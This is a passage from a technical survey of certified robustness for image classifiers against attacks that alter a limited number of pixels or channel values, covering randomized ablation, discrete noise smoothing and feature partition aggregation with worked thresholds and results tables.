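The table also shows why a certificate should stay in its own unit until it is compared with an attack budget. The 6-channel certificate covers this joint budget, but someone who first converted it to 2 pixels would conclude that it does not.

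A certificate for a joint budget of k pixels and m channel values can also be converted. When both limits matter, it guarantees robustness to changes in any k channel values or any ⌊m/3⌋ whole pixels. For example, a joint certificate for 4 pixels and 6 channel values covers any 4 channel values or any 2 whole pixels. It is weaker than a certificate for 4 pixels alone or 6 channel values alone, so it is easier to obtain.

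*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published work. It considers an attacker who can alter a limited number of entities, such as the pixels of an image or the nodes of a graph, and whose total change is also limited. On graphs, the second limit is also a count. The citation dataset has 2,810 nodes with 2,879 binary features each, and one attacker controls a single node and can delete up to 40 of its features. If nodes stand for pixels and features for channel values, this is a joint budget of the kind described above.

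For images, Scholten and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One setting allows changes to up to 3 pixels with a length of up to 0.35, where colours are on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can set one channel to any value on that scale can always change it by at least 0.5, so this certificate does not cover even a channel budget of 1.

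The method smooths a classifier by adding noise to a random selection of pixels in each copy of the image. Each pixel is selected with probability p, so all r attacked pixels are selected with probability p^r. The original and altered images can produce the same noisy copy only when all r are selected. The proof applies an existing noise certificate to those cases and assumes the worst case for the remaining share of copies, 1 − p^r. At p = 0.85, which did well on CIFAR-10, that share is 39% for 3 attacked pixels. At this setting, the proof cannot certify more than 4 pixels, however good the classifier, because p^r must stay above one half.

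Two special cases show what the older certificates leave out. With p = 1, every pixel receives noise, and the proof does not use the limit on the number of pixels. If the method hides the selected pixels instead of adding noise to them, the proof does not use the limit on the size of the change.

Scholten and colleagues report better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy than either older approach, hiding or noise, on both CIFAR-10 and citation graph data. For images they tried 1,000 settings of their own method against 50 for hiding and 100 for noise, so the wider search may explain some of the advantage. On the citation graph data they tried 1,000 settings of each method, and theirs still did better. Their theorem accepts any noise that acts on each number independently, so noise designed for a budget that counts changed channel values should give a true joint certificate for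 colour images. Their image experiments use only Gaussian noise.

### Other numbers of channels

For images with C channels per pixel, C replaces 3 throughout:

- r pixels guarantee r channel values;
- m channel values guarantee ⌊m/C⌋ pixels;
- the true radii satisfy r_px ≤ r_ch ≤ C·r_px + C − 1.

| Channels per pixel | Example | Pixels guaranteed by 12 channel values | True channel radius if the true pixel radius is 1 |
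|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | greyscale | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | RGB | 4 | 1–5 |
| 4 | RGB and near-infrared | 3 | 1–7 |
| 13 | multi-band satellite image | 0 | 1–25 |

The pixel-to-channel rule is the same however many channels an image has, but the channel-to-pixel rule gives a weaker guarantee as the number of channels grows. On a 13-band image, a certificate for 12 channel values does not cover an attack on even one pixel, because that attack can change all 13 of the pixel's values. Anyone who needs a pixel guarantee for such an image will have to certify pixels directly.

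Groups can also differ in size. A certificate for m values guarantees t whole groups, where t is the largest number for which the t biggest groups contain at most m values in total. Suppose four sensors supply 8, 3, 1 and 1 values. A certificate for 8 values covers the loss of any one sensor, one for 11 covers any two, one for 12 covers any three, and one for 13 covers all four.

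## Certifying by hiding random pixels or random channel values

Randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2019, classifies many copies of an image, each with almost everything randomly hidden, and takes a majority vote. The method can hide either pixels or single channel values, and the certified budget is measured in whichever unit is hidden.

### From an image to a vote

Let d be the number of units in the image and e the number that each copy keeps.

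1. Pick e of the d units at random, with every set of e equally likely, and replace all the others with a symbol meaning "hidden".
2. Run the base classifier on the result and record its label.
3. Repeat with fresh random picks.
4. Return the most frequent label.

An ordinary network does badly on such copies, so Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on images with the same number of pixels kept. To save time, they hide the same pixels in every image of a training batch.

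Levine and Feizi double the number of channels so that the network can distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel (r, g, b) becomes (r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b), and a hidden pixel becomes six zeros. No real colour has that code, because each value and its complement add up to 1. The same code can hide a single channel, so a pixel with only its red value hidden becomes (0, g, b, 0, 1 − g, 1 − b).

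The encoding of hidden pixels mattered little. Filling them with the average colour of the training set lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.25% to 77.71% and left the median certified radius at 7 pixels. On MNIST, the median certified radius fell from 8 pixels to 7.

The proof requires only that the base classifier receives nothing that depends on hidden units. The fill colour can therefore be the training-set average, but not the average of the image under test, because one altered pixel would then change the fill colour in every copy, including the copies that hide that pixel.

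### The bound and its proof

If an image has ten pixels and each copy keeps two, there are 45 possible copies, few enough to classify them all. An attacker who alters one pixel can affect only the 9 copies that keep it. If the winning label has 32 votes, the attacker can take away at most 9, leaving 23 of 45, still a majority. An attacker who alters two pixels can affect 17 copies, so the label needs 40 votes to be sure of keeping its majority. An attacker who alters three pixels can affect 24 copies, more than half, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the label.

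The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose an attacker alters ρ of the d units.

- A copy that keeps none of the altered units is identical whether it comes from the original image or the altered one, so the base classifier gives it the same label both times.
- There are C(d, e) ways to choose the kept units, and C(d − ρ, e) of them avoid every altered unit.
- The share of copies that include at least one altered unit is therefore

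Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, e) / C(d, e).

- Let p be the share of all copies of the original image that receive the winning label. At worst, every affected copy voted for that label before the attack and votes for another one afterwards. The label's share after the attack is then p − Δ.

If **p − Δ > 1/2**, the label keeps its majority and the prediction cannot change. Since Δ grows with ρ, the certificate also covers every smaller attack. The proof holds for any network, whichever units the attacker picks and whatever their new values, so knowing the network's weights doesn't help an attacker get past the bound.

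Let q = e/d be the kept fraction. When ρ is much smaller than d, Δ is close to 1 − (1 − q)^ρ. Even with a perfect base classifier, the radius cannot exceed the largest ρ for which Δ is below one half, which is roughly 0.69/q units when q is small.

A variant keeps each unit independently with probability q instead of a fixed number of units. Scholten and colleagues point out that Δ is then exactly 1 − (1 − q)^ρ, which is slightly smaller than with a fixed number. The gain is largest for inputs with few units. In the ten-pixel example, Δ for two altered pixels falls from 0.378 to 0.36.

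### Estimating the vote

Keeping 75 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image allows about 10¹¹⁵ possible copies, so a program has to estimate p from a sample. Levine and Feizi's procedure uses 1,000 copies to pick the winning label and another 10,000 to bound that label's share. The two samples must be separate. If the same sample were used for both, a label that was overrepresented in it by chance would be more likely to win, and its estimated share would be too high.

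Suppose 9,400 of the 10,000 copies receive the winning label. The lower bound on p at 95% confidence is then about 0.936. For seven altered pixels, Δ is 0.414, and 0.936 − 0.414 = 0.522, which is above the required 0.5. For eight, Δ is 0.457 and the difference is only 0.479, so the certified radius is 7 pixels. About 9,185 votes would have been just enough for the same radius.

### The hidden unit sets the certified unit

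In the proof, ρ counts the altered units that must all be hidden for a copy to be unaffected. When the copies hide whole pixels, a copy that keeps an altered pixel is affected whether one colour changed or all three, so ρ counts pixels. When each channel value is kept or hidden separately, a copy can show a pixel's green value and hide its altered red one, so ρ counts channel values.

Hiding pixels uses one random mask shared by all three colour channels, while hiding channel values uses a separate random mask for each channel. In code, the two may differ by a single array dimension, so the mask's shape is a good first thing to check in an implementation.

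The rule applies to units of any size. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, call the method the random subspace method and define it for any input that splits into features, such as the words of a text. If the copies of an image hid patches of 14 × 14 pixels, a radius of one patch would cover any change to the 196 pixels in a single patch, but two altered pixels in different patches would count as two units. For text, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares defences that randomise tokens (words or pieces of words) with SmoothLLM, which randomises characters, and notes that the SmoothLLM certificates count characters.

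### Equal fractions of pixels and of channel values

Levine and Feizi hid only whole pixels. The figures below for channel values come from putting d = 3,072 into their formula.

If the base classifier sees 75 of 1,024 pixels, or 7.3% of the image, certifying seven pixels requires p above about 0.914. Eight pixels require 0.957 and nine require 0.997, which means fewer than about 20 of 10,000 sampled votes can go to other classes. For ten pixels Δ is 0.534, so no base classifier can reach that radius.

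Keeping 225 of 3,072 channel values retains the same fraction, so the thresholds hardly change, but they now apply to channel values instead of pixels. Certifying against seven altered values requires p above 0.913, nine requires p above 0.996, and ten is impossible. Since repainting a pixel can change three channel values, a certificate for nine values covers three whole pixels.

| Whole pixels repainted | p needed when hiding pixels (75 kept) | p needed when hiding channel values (225 kept) |
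|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.704 |
| 2 | 0.641 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.763 | impossible |
| 7 | 0.914 | impossible |
| 9 | 0.997 | impossible |
| 10 | impossible | impossible |

The base classifier receives 225 channel values either way. When whole pixels are hidden, it receives all three values at each of 75 pixels. When channel values are hidden individually, it receives at least one value at an average of 209 pixels, about a fifth of the image. On average, about 193 of these pixels show one value, 15 show two, and fewer than one shows all three.

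It isn't obvious which is easier to classify. The three colours of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so the second and third add less information than the first, and spreading the visible values over more positions might reveal more of an object's shape. But Levine and Feizi found in their 2020 work on patches that a connected block or strip gives much higher base accuracy than scattered pixels at a similar Δ, even though neighbouring pixels also carry overlapping information. That experiment didn't separate the colours, so it doesn't settle the question, but it shows that two ways of hiding with the same Δ can produce quite different certificates.

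### Keeping fewer channel values

Someone who hides channel values but wants a pixel guarantee could keep fewer values to lower Δ. To match the seven-pixel threshold of 0.914, a copy must be likely enough to avoid all 21 altered values. This means at most 76 values can be kept, about a third of the 225 in the pixel version. They fall on about 74 different pixels, so the network receives mostly one colour value per pixel there, instead of all three at 75 pixels.

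For a pixel budget, hiding whole pixels is a better choice than hiding channel values, whatever fraction is kept, at least when units are kept independently. Suppose the channel version keeps each value with probability q. At least one of a pixel's three values is then visible with probability 1 − (1 − q)³. A defender who hides whole pixels can keep each pixel with that probability, then discard colours from the kept pixels at random so that the patterns match those of the channel version. The base classifier then receives the same kinds of copies, and the chance that a copy shows none of r altered pixels is (1 − q)^(3r) in both versions, so the pixel certificates are equal. But the defender could also leave the discarded colours in, and a well-trained network should do at least as well with them.

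It is less clear which version is better for a channel budget. At equal kept fractions, both need almost the same p to certify seven channel values, because an attacker can put each of the seven in a different pixel. The version whose copies the base classifier labels more reliably will give the larger channel radius, and finding out which one that is requires an experiment. The nearest evidence comes from graphs, where Bojchevski and colleagues tried hiding individual node attributes. According to Scholten and colleagues, this did worse than randomly changing attributes, which Bojchevski and colleagues proposed in the same work. Hiding all of a node's attributes, the counterpart of hiding a whole pixel, gave strong certificates against attackers who control entire nodes.

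### The 2019 results

Levine and Feizi tried different numbers of kept pixels on all three standard datasets. The last column below, calculated from the formula for Δ, gives the largest radius possible for any base classifier.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified radius (pixels) | Ceiling (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 32.32% | none | 101 |
| MNIST | 25 | 93.05% | 5 | 21 |
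| MNIST | 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 60 | 97.78% | 7 | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.41% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74.21% | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.25% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 80.91% | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 125 | 83.25% | 5 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.22% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.75% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 | 17 |

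The median first rises and then falls as the number of kept pixels grows. When very few pixels are kept, the base classifier is wrong too often to produce a large majority. Keeping many pixels makes its votes more reliable, but an altered pixel then appears in too many copies.

On CIFAR-10 with 100 or more pixels kept, the median is already at the ceiling, so a better network could certify more images but couldn't raise the median. With 25 pixels kept, the ceiling is 27 and the median is only 6, so a network that classified very sparse images well would raise the median a lot.

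The ImageNet medians are low mainly because the classifiers are wrong on so many images. Among the images certified for the correct class, the medians were 63, 33 and 16 pixels for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 kept pixels, close to the ceilings of 69, 34 and 17. These results come from only 400 validation images, so a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy could be due to chance.

The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The same type of network without ablation reaches 93.02% on CIFAR-10 and 76.15% on ImageNet. Some of the drop on CIFAR-10 comes from overfitting. With 75 pixels kept, the base classifier labelled 99.33% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.08% of ablated test images. This surprised Levine and Feizi, because training would hardly ever have repeated the same ablated image. A larger network, ResNet-50, raised the test figure only to 75.22%.

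### A tighter radius and its limits

The condition p − Δ > 1/2 assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, bound the rivals' shares separately. If p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the prediction is safe when

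p₁ − p₂ > 2Δ,

because the attacker can take at most Δ from the winner and give at most Δ to the runner-up. Levine and Feizi had stated this condition too, but they used the simpler one, partly because bounding many labels at once adds estimation error. Jia and colleagues also round each bound to the nearest share that a whole number of copies could produce, upwards for the winner and downwards for the rivals.

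The separate bound helps most when the vote is split. Suppose copies keep 15 of 1,024 pixels, the winner has at least 45% of the votes and no rival has more than 10%. The simpler condition certifies nothing, because 45% is not a majority. The new condition requires Δ to be below 0.175, which holds for up to 12 altered pixels. The separate bound does not raise the ceiling, because p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed 1 and Δ must still be less than one half.

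Jia and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, with 100,000 copies per image and an error rate of 0.001. Against five altered pixels, the separate bounds raised certified accuracy from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. The practical gain came from better estimates of the vote. The rounding made a negligible difference, as expected with so many possible copies. A CIFAR-10 image with 50 pixels kept, the setting they used, has about 10⁸⁵, and an ImageNet image has far more.

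They also prove that the radius is tight. If the radius is r, then for any attack on more than r units, there is a base classifier that fits the known bounds on the vote shares but for which the original label loses the vote or ties. Certifying even one more unit therefore requires information about the network beyond those bounds.

The theorem also implies that a radius of r pixels from ablation guarantees robustness to changes in only r channel values, unless the defender knows more about the network. This is because the worst-case base classifier may react to any change in a pixel, however small.

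In top-k prediction, a classifier returns its k most frequent labels, and the certificate guarantees that the correct one stays among them. The title includes "almost" because the radius may be one unit short of the best possible when k is greater than 1. To push a label out of the top three, an attacker must raise three other labels above it, and each affected copy can vote for only one of them. With a unanimous vote, the label stays in the top three if 1 − Δ > Δ/3, so Δ can go up to 0.75 instead of 0.5. With 1,000 ImageNet pixels kept, this doubles the maximum radius from 34 pixels to 68.

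Jia and colleagues certified that the correct label stays in the top three for 69.2% of ImageNet images and 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker changes any five pixels. An earlier top-k certificate for attacks of limited Euclidean length reached only 9.0% on ImageNet after conversion to five pixels. The 69.2% is not comparable to ordinary certified accuracies, because it also counts images where the correct label comes second or third. The comparable top-1 result is the 60.8% above. These budgets are counted in pixels, though one sentence in the paper about colour channels is ambiguous.

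### Where ablation stands in 2025 and 2026

Hammoudeh and Lowd improved on the 2019 medians for this method by retuning the number of pixels kept with the improved certificate. They reached a median of 10 pixels on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, though their own method reaches 13 on CIFAR-10. The retuned CIFAR-10 classifier keeps only 15 pixels per copy and is right on 64.7% of unaltered images, compared with 78.25% for the 2019 classifier, which keeps 75. The improved certificate also covers 37.3% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 24 pixels, up from 29.0% with the original certificate.

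Inputs with few features are harder to certify. On a weather dataset with 128 features, Hammoudeh and Lowd's best ablation setting kept 45 of them, and the median certified radius was one feature. The radius can't be larger at this setting, because at least one of two altered features would appear in 58% of the copies, more than half. Predicting the temperature requires a good part of the record, which limits how many features can be hidden.

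The main complaint about ablation is still its running time. Hammoudeh and Lowd took 5.4 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image using 100,000 copies on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. In November 2026, Deng and colleagues still describe ablation as giving strong certificates but requiring significant running time. They test their own verifier on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of only three pixels.

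Much recent work applies random hiding to text. Wang and Jia list defences that mask random words in copies of a prompt and take a vote across the copies on whether the prompt is harmful. They also use the votes to score each feature. Among the copies that contain the feature, they take the share that received the winning label and divide it by the total number of features. The scores add up to the winner's total share and take about 0.03 seconds to compute, because the votes already exist. They prove limits on how far an attacker can change the prediction while keeping the altered features out of the highest-scoring group. For a photograph, the same scores could point to the pixels that an attacker changed.

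*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies models that take both text and images, and hiding text tokens is one of its options. Such a joint certificate has a separate budget for each input, so a reader has to check the unit of each budget.

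## Certifying by replacing values with random noise

A defender can overwrite most of an image with random values, rather than hiding most of it, so that the base classifier has to rely on the values left unchanged. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) worked out how many altered values such a classifier can withstand. Their image certificates are measured in channel values, but a small change to the noise gives certificates measured in pixels.

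### The noise

Suppose each number in the input has K + 1 possible levels. An ordinary channel value has 256, so K is 255. In each copy of the image, every number independently does one of two things:

- it keeps its value, with probability α;
- it moves to one of the other K levels, each with probability β = (1 − α)/K.

With α = 0.1, β is about 0.0035. A copy of a CIFAR-10 image then has about 307 original channel values and 2,765 random ones, and nothing marks which are which. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label over many copies, as with ablation.

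The proof for ablation relies on copies that hide every altered value. Random noise doesn't produce such copies. It can turn any value into any other, so every possible copy could have come from either the original image or the altered one. But some copies are much more likely to come from one image than from the other, and the proof for random noise sorts copies by the ratio of the two probabilities.

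### One changed value

Say an attacker changes one red value from 120 to 200. All the other numbers in the image get the same noise either way, so only the noisy version of this red value matters. With α = 0.1, the possible copies fall into three groups.

| Red value in the copy | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.1000 | 0.0035 | 28.3 |
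| any of the other 254 levels | 0.8965 | 0.8965 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.0035 | 0.1000 | 0.035 |

Let p be the winning label's share of the votes on the original image. The certificate has to hold for every base classifier that could have produced this share, so it considers the worst one. That classifier gives the winning label to the copies that lose the most probability when the image changes. It starts with the copies where red is 120, which use up α of the share p but are worth only β after the attack. The remaining p − α comes from the middle group, which is worth the same before and after. The winning label's share after the attack is therefore

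β + (p − α),

and it stays above one half if

**p > 1/2 + α − β.**

For α = 0.1 and 256 levels, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.0035, or about 0.596. The formula holds when α is between β and 1/2. For a larger α, the middle group is too small to supply the rest of the majority, and the condition becomes p > 1 − β/(2α).

Lee and colleagues prove that the same greedy procedure works for any number of changed values. It sorts the groups by ratio and gives the winning label to those with the highest ratios until their probabilities before the attack add up to p. It then adds up the probabilities of those same groups after the attack. No certificate that uses only p can do better when there are two classes. With more classes, the result is still valid but may be conservative.

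If every possible noisy copy of an image got the same label, that label would be certified against any number of changes, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* points out for the same kind of noise on text. This is because every copy of an altered image is also a possible copy of the original. In practice, p is estimated by sampling, which can never establish that it is exactly 1.

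### Why the published certificates count channel values

For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues treat an image as a list of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers and apply the noise to each number separately. Their radius r counts the numbers that differ, so r = 1 covers a change to one colour channel of one pixel.

The threshold for three changed values, enough to cover a whole pixel, follows from the same procedure. Score each copy by the number of the three values that match the original minus the number that match the altered image. Copies with the same score have the same ratio, so there are seven groups. These are their probabilities for α = 0.1 and 256 levels:

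| Score | From the original | From the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0010 | under 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0269 | under 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.2412 | 0.0085 |
| 0 | 0.7224 | 0.7224 |
| −1 | 0.0085 | 0.2412 |
| −2 | under 0.0001 | 0.0269 |
| −3 | under 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The three groups with positive scores contribute 0.2691 to p but have a total probability of only 0.0085 after the attack. To reach one half after the attack, the worst classifier needs another 0.4915 from the group with score 0, whose probability is the same before and after. The threshold for p is therefore 0.2691 + 0.4915, or about **0.761**.

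A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The noise is equivalent to keeping each value with probability α − β, about 0.0965, and otherwise drawing a new value from all 256 levels, including the original one. If all three altered values are redrawn, which happens with probability 0.9035³, or 0.738, the attack has no effect on that copy. The attack can therefore change at most 26.2% of the votes, so p above 0.762 is always enough.

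Because the noise replaces each value independently, the threshold is the same for three changed values in one pixel as for three scattered over the image. Knowing that an attacker's changes all lie in one pixel therefore doesn't improve the certificate.

### Making a pixel one symbol

Lee and colleagues say their method applies to any fixed-length sequence of symbols from a finite set, such as a hand of playing cards. A pixel can therefore be treated as one symbol with 256³ = 16,777,216 possible colours. They did not try treating pixels this way. The thresholds below come from putting that number into their procedure.

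The new noise keeps a pixel's whole colour with probability α and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 16,777,215 colours. With α = 0.1, β falls to about 0.00000005, and the threshold for one repainted pixel is

1/2 + 0.1 − 0.00000005, or about **0.600**,

compared with 0.761 when each channel has its own noise. The certified radius is now in pixels. It makes no difference whether the attacker changes one, two or three colours of a pixel, because any change produces a different symbol.

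| Whole pixels repainted | p needed, separate noise per channel | p needed, one symbol per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.990 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.910 |
| 6 | 0.9997 | 0.969 |
| 7 | 0.9998 | 0.9999998 |

At seven pixels the order reverses. An altered channel value has a 0.35% chance of returning to its original level, which makes copies of the two images harder to tell apart, while an altered pixel has almost no chance of returning to its original colour among 16.7 million. Certifying seven pixels with the pixel noise would take about 37 million sampled copies at 99.9% confidence, even if every copy received the same label. A defender who needs to certify seven pixels should use a smaller α. With α = 0.05, the threshold for seven pixels is about 0.802.

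The code needs to choose at random, once per pixel, whether to keep or replace the pixel's colour. For a replacement, it can draw red, green and blue independently from 0 to 255 and draw again if the result is exactly the original colour. Forcing every channel to differ from its original value would exclude the roughly 1% of possible replacement colours that match the original in at least one channel, so the thresholds above would no longer apply.

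### What the change does to the classifier's task

When α = 0.1, both kinds of noise leave about a tenth of the channel values unchanged, but in different patterns. With separate noise per channel, a pixel keeps all three colour values with probability 0.001, so about one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image does. About 278 pixels keep at least one original value, usually alongside random ones. With one symbol per pixel, the three channels are kept or replaced together, so about 102 pixels keep their full colour and the other 922 are random.

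As with ablation, only an experiment could settle which copies are easier to classify, and nobody seems to have published one.

Pixel noise and channel noise can be compared without an experiment. If the pixel noise keeps each pixel's colours with probability 0.262, the threshold for one pixel is 0.762, almost the same as for channel noise with α = 0.1. About 269 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are then intact. A program could turn these copies into channel-noise copies by randomising some of the colours in each pixel, so the pixel-noise copies contain at least as much information. For a budget of one pixel, the defender gets better copies with almost no change in the threshold. This setting is unsuitable for three pixels because it requires a nearly unanimous vote, while the channel noise requires a threshold of only 0.990.

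With so many colours, though, the pixel noise has little advantage over hiding pixels. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* proves that, for the same p and the same probability of keeping each symbol, random replacement certifies at least as much as masking, and that the difference vanishes as the number of possible symbols grows. The paper also warns that p may be lower with random replacement. This is likely for images, because a program can turn a copy with hidden pixels into a noisy one by filling them with random colours, but it can't reliably tell from a noisy copy which pixels were replaced. Hiding whole pixels is therefore the better starting point for a pixel budget. Random replacement is more attractive when each unit has few possible values, as in black-and-white images.

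### The 2019 experiments on digits

Lee and colleagues first tested their noise on MNIST digits after converting every pixel to black or white. They trained a small convolutional network on noisy copies and chose α = 0.8 using a separate validation set. Each pixel has one value, so these results are measured in pixels. They also cover changes to the original grey levels if this conversion is part of the classifier, since altering one grey pixel changes at most one converted pixel.

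| Pixels changed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 77.4% |
| 3 | 53.9% |
| 4 | 52.4% |
| 5 | 35.7% |
| 6 | 20.2% |
| 7 | 9.7% |

The median certified radius is 4 pixels. The drop between 3 and 4 pixels is small because the thresholds for this noise, 0.9922 and 0.9928, are so close that almost every image that passes the first also passes the second.

The comparison method was Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every value and certifies changes of limited Euclidean length. When values range from 0 to 1, changing r of them moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most √r, so a certified Euclidean radius of √r also covers changes to any r values. A network trained with Gaussian noise had an average certified radius of 2.38 pixels, compared with 3.46 for the new method. Part of this gain comes from the proof, because Gaussian-style certificates for the new method's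 network averaged only 1.80 pixels.

Lee and colleagues also searched every possible change to one or two pixels. The true robust accuracy was 95.4% for one pixel and 92.6% for two, compared with certified accuracies of 92.1% and 77.4%. About 15% of the test images are therefore robust to two-pixel changes but not certified, because the worst-case classifier in the proof is much more fragile than the real network.

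A proof that uses the structure of the classifier can close this gap. Lee and colleagues used decision trees that test each feature at most once, which let them calculate the exact effect of the worst attack on the smoothed tree. On a dataset of 1,513 molecules with 1,024 yes-or-no features each, the guaranteed prediction probability was on average 0.358 higher than the general bound for one changed feature and 0.402 higher for two. Deep networks lack this simple structure, so their image certificates use only the vote.

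### The 2019 experiments on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for each of five values of α and tested every hundredth validation image. They sampled 100,000 copies per image at 99.9% confidence. The results below count channel values, and the last two columns also give the share of images certified against one and two whole pixels.

| α | Accuracy | 1 value | 3 values (1 pixel) | 6 values (2 pixels) |
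|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.6% | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 33.8% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 30.0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.4% | 44.8% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 35.0% | 31.4% | 24.8% | 15.0% |

The best median certified radius is 1 channel value, with α at 0.3 or 0.4, so the median in whole pixels is zero. With α = 0.5, certifying three values, enough to cover one pixel, requires p above 0.99998, but 100,000 identical votes only establish that p is above about 0.9999. Using more noisy copies of each image could make some of the zeros in the table positive.

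The paper's main comparison picks the best α separately for each radius. Certified accuracy then falls from 53.8% at a radius of one value to 17.6% at seven, compared with 37.2% and 13.8% for Gaussian noise. No single classifier achieves all of the higher figures. The one that reaches 53.8% at one value certifies nothing at seven, and the one that reaches 17.6% at seven reaches 44.8% at one.

### A faster calculation and noise for sparse data

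Lee and colleagues grouped copies by how many values in the whole image had changed. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, which allows billions of groups in principle. The probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so they used exact whole-number calculations, which took about four days for each combination of α and radius. Each calculation is needed only once because the thresholds work for any classifier and any image of that size.

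Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, shortened this computation by considering only the values that the attacker changed. The noise on the other values is the same for both images and cancels out. That leaves 2r + 1 groups for r changes, whatever the size of the image, as in the seven-row table above. Their program computed an ImageNet certificate in 2.5 milliseconds. The certified accuracies they list are within about a percentage point of Lee and colleagues' best results over all settings. However, they state a single setting, α = 0.2, for which the earlier paper reports 44.8% for one changed value, not 54%. This discrepancy does not affect the gain in speed.

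Bojchevski and colleagues also let zeros and non-zeros change at different rates, which matters for data that is mostly zeros. In the citation dataset that Scholten and colleagues also used, each document has 2,879 features that record which words it contains, and only about 51 of them are ones. Flipping every entry with probability 0.1 would add about 283 false words. Flipping zeros with probability 0.01 and ones with probability 0.6 adds only about 28, and it raised the average certified radius from 2.03 to 9.99 for deleted words and to 3.38 for added words.

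On black-and-white MNIST digits, the same idea certified more images against attacks that erase white pixels and about as many against attacks that add them. It is less useful for colour photographs, where a zero is the darkest level of one channel and is not necessarily common. The certificate counts individual entries in a list, so on an RGB image stored as 3N numbers it counts channel values, as does the method it extends.

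### What later versions count

Later work has applied discrete noise mainly to graphs and text. The unit is always whatever the noise changes in one independent step.

| Method | What the noise changes | What the certificate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, colour images | each channel value | channel values |
| Bojchevski and colleagues | each entry, with separate rates for zeros and non-zeros | entries added and entries removed |
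| Scholten and colleagues, graph version | features of randomly selected nodes | nodes, with limits on features added and deleted |
| *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* | each text token | tokens |
| *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations* | text tokens, with Gaussian noise on the image | tokens, and the Euclidean size of the image change |

Scholten and colleagues use the noise of Bojchevski and colleagues inside a second random selection to obtain limits on both nodes and features.

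The last method in the table, from *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, has a sparse budget only for the text. Certified accuracy fell much faster as the image budget grew when the attacker could also change a single token.

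## Certifying by design: separate models for separate pixels, and distance to boxes

Random hiding and random noise both need thousands of copies of each image to estimate a vote. Two other designs have certificates that a program can calculate exactly. Feature partition aggregation divides the pixels among separate models, so an altered pixel reaches only one of them. Box-NN counts the pixels in an image that fall outside the ranges it has learned for each class.

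### One model for each group of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd presented feature partition aggregation at the AAAI conference in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Divide the features into T groups that do not overlap.
2. Train one model on each group, using only that group's features.
3. Let each model vote on a new image from its own features.
4. Return the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label that comes first in the class list wins.

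One altered feature can change at most one vote. Switching a vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so the certified radius is

r = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where v₁ and v₂ are the two vote counts, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 25 models classify an image, with 15 votes for cat, 6 for dog and 4 for other labels. The lead is 9, so the radius is 4. Switching four votes from cat to dog leaves cat ahead by 11 to 10, and switching a fifth puts dog ahead. If the vote were 14 to 6, four switches would produce a tie at 10. Cat comes before dog in the CIFAR-10 class list, so cat would win the tie and the radius would still be 4. If dog were leading cat by 14 to 6, the radius would be 3. The largest radius that 25 models can certify is 12 features, which requires a unanimous vote.

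### A run-off between the top two labels

Plain voting ignores how the models that chose other labels score the two leading ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a run-off, a rule that Rezaei and colleagues had designed for a related defence. The two labels with the most votes go to a second round, where the same models vote again, each for whichever of the two it scores higher.

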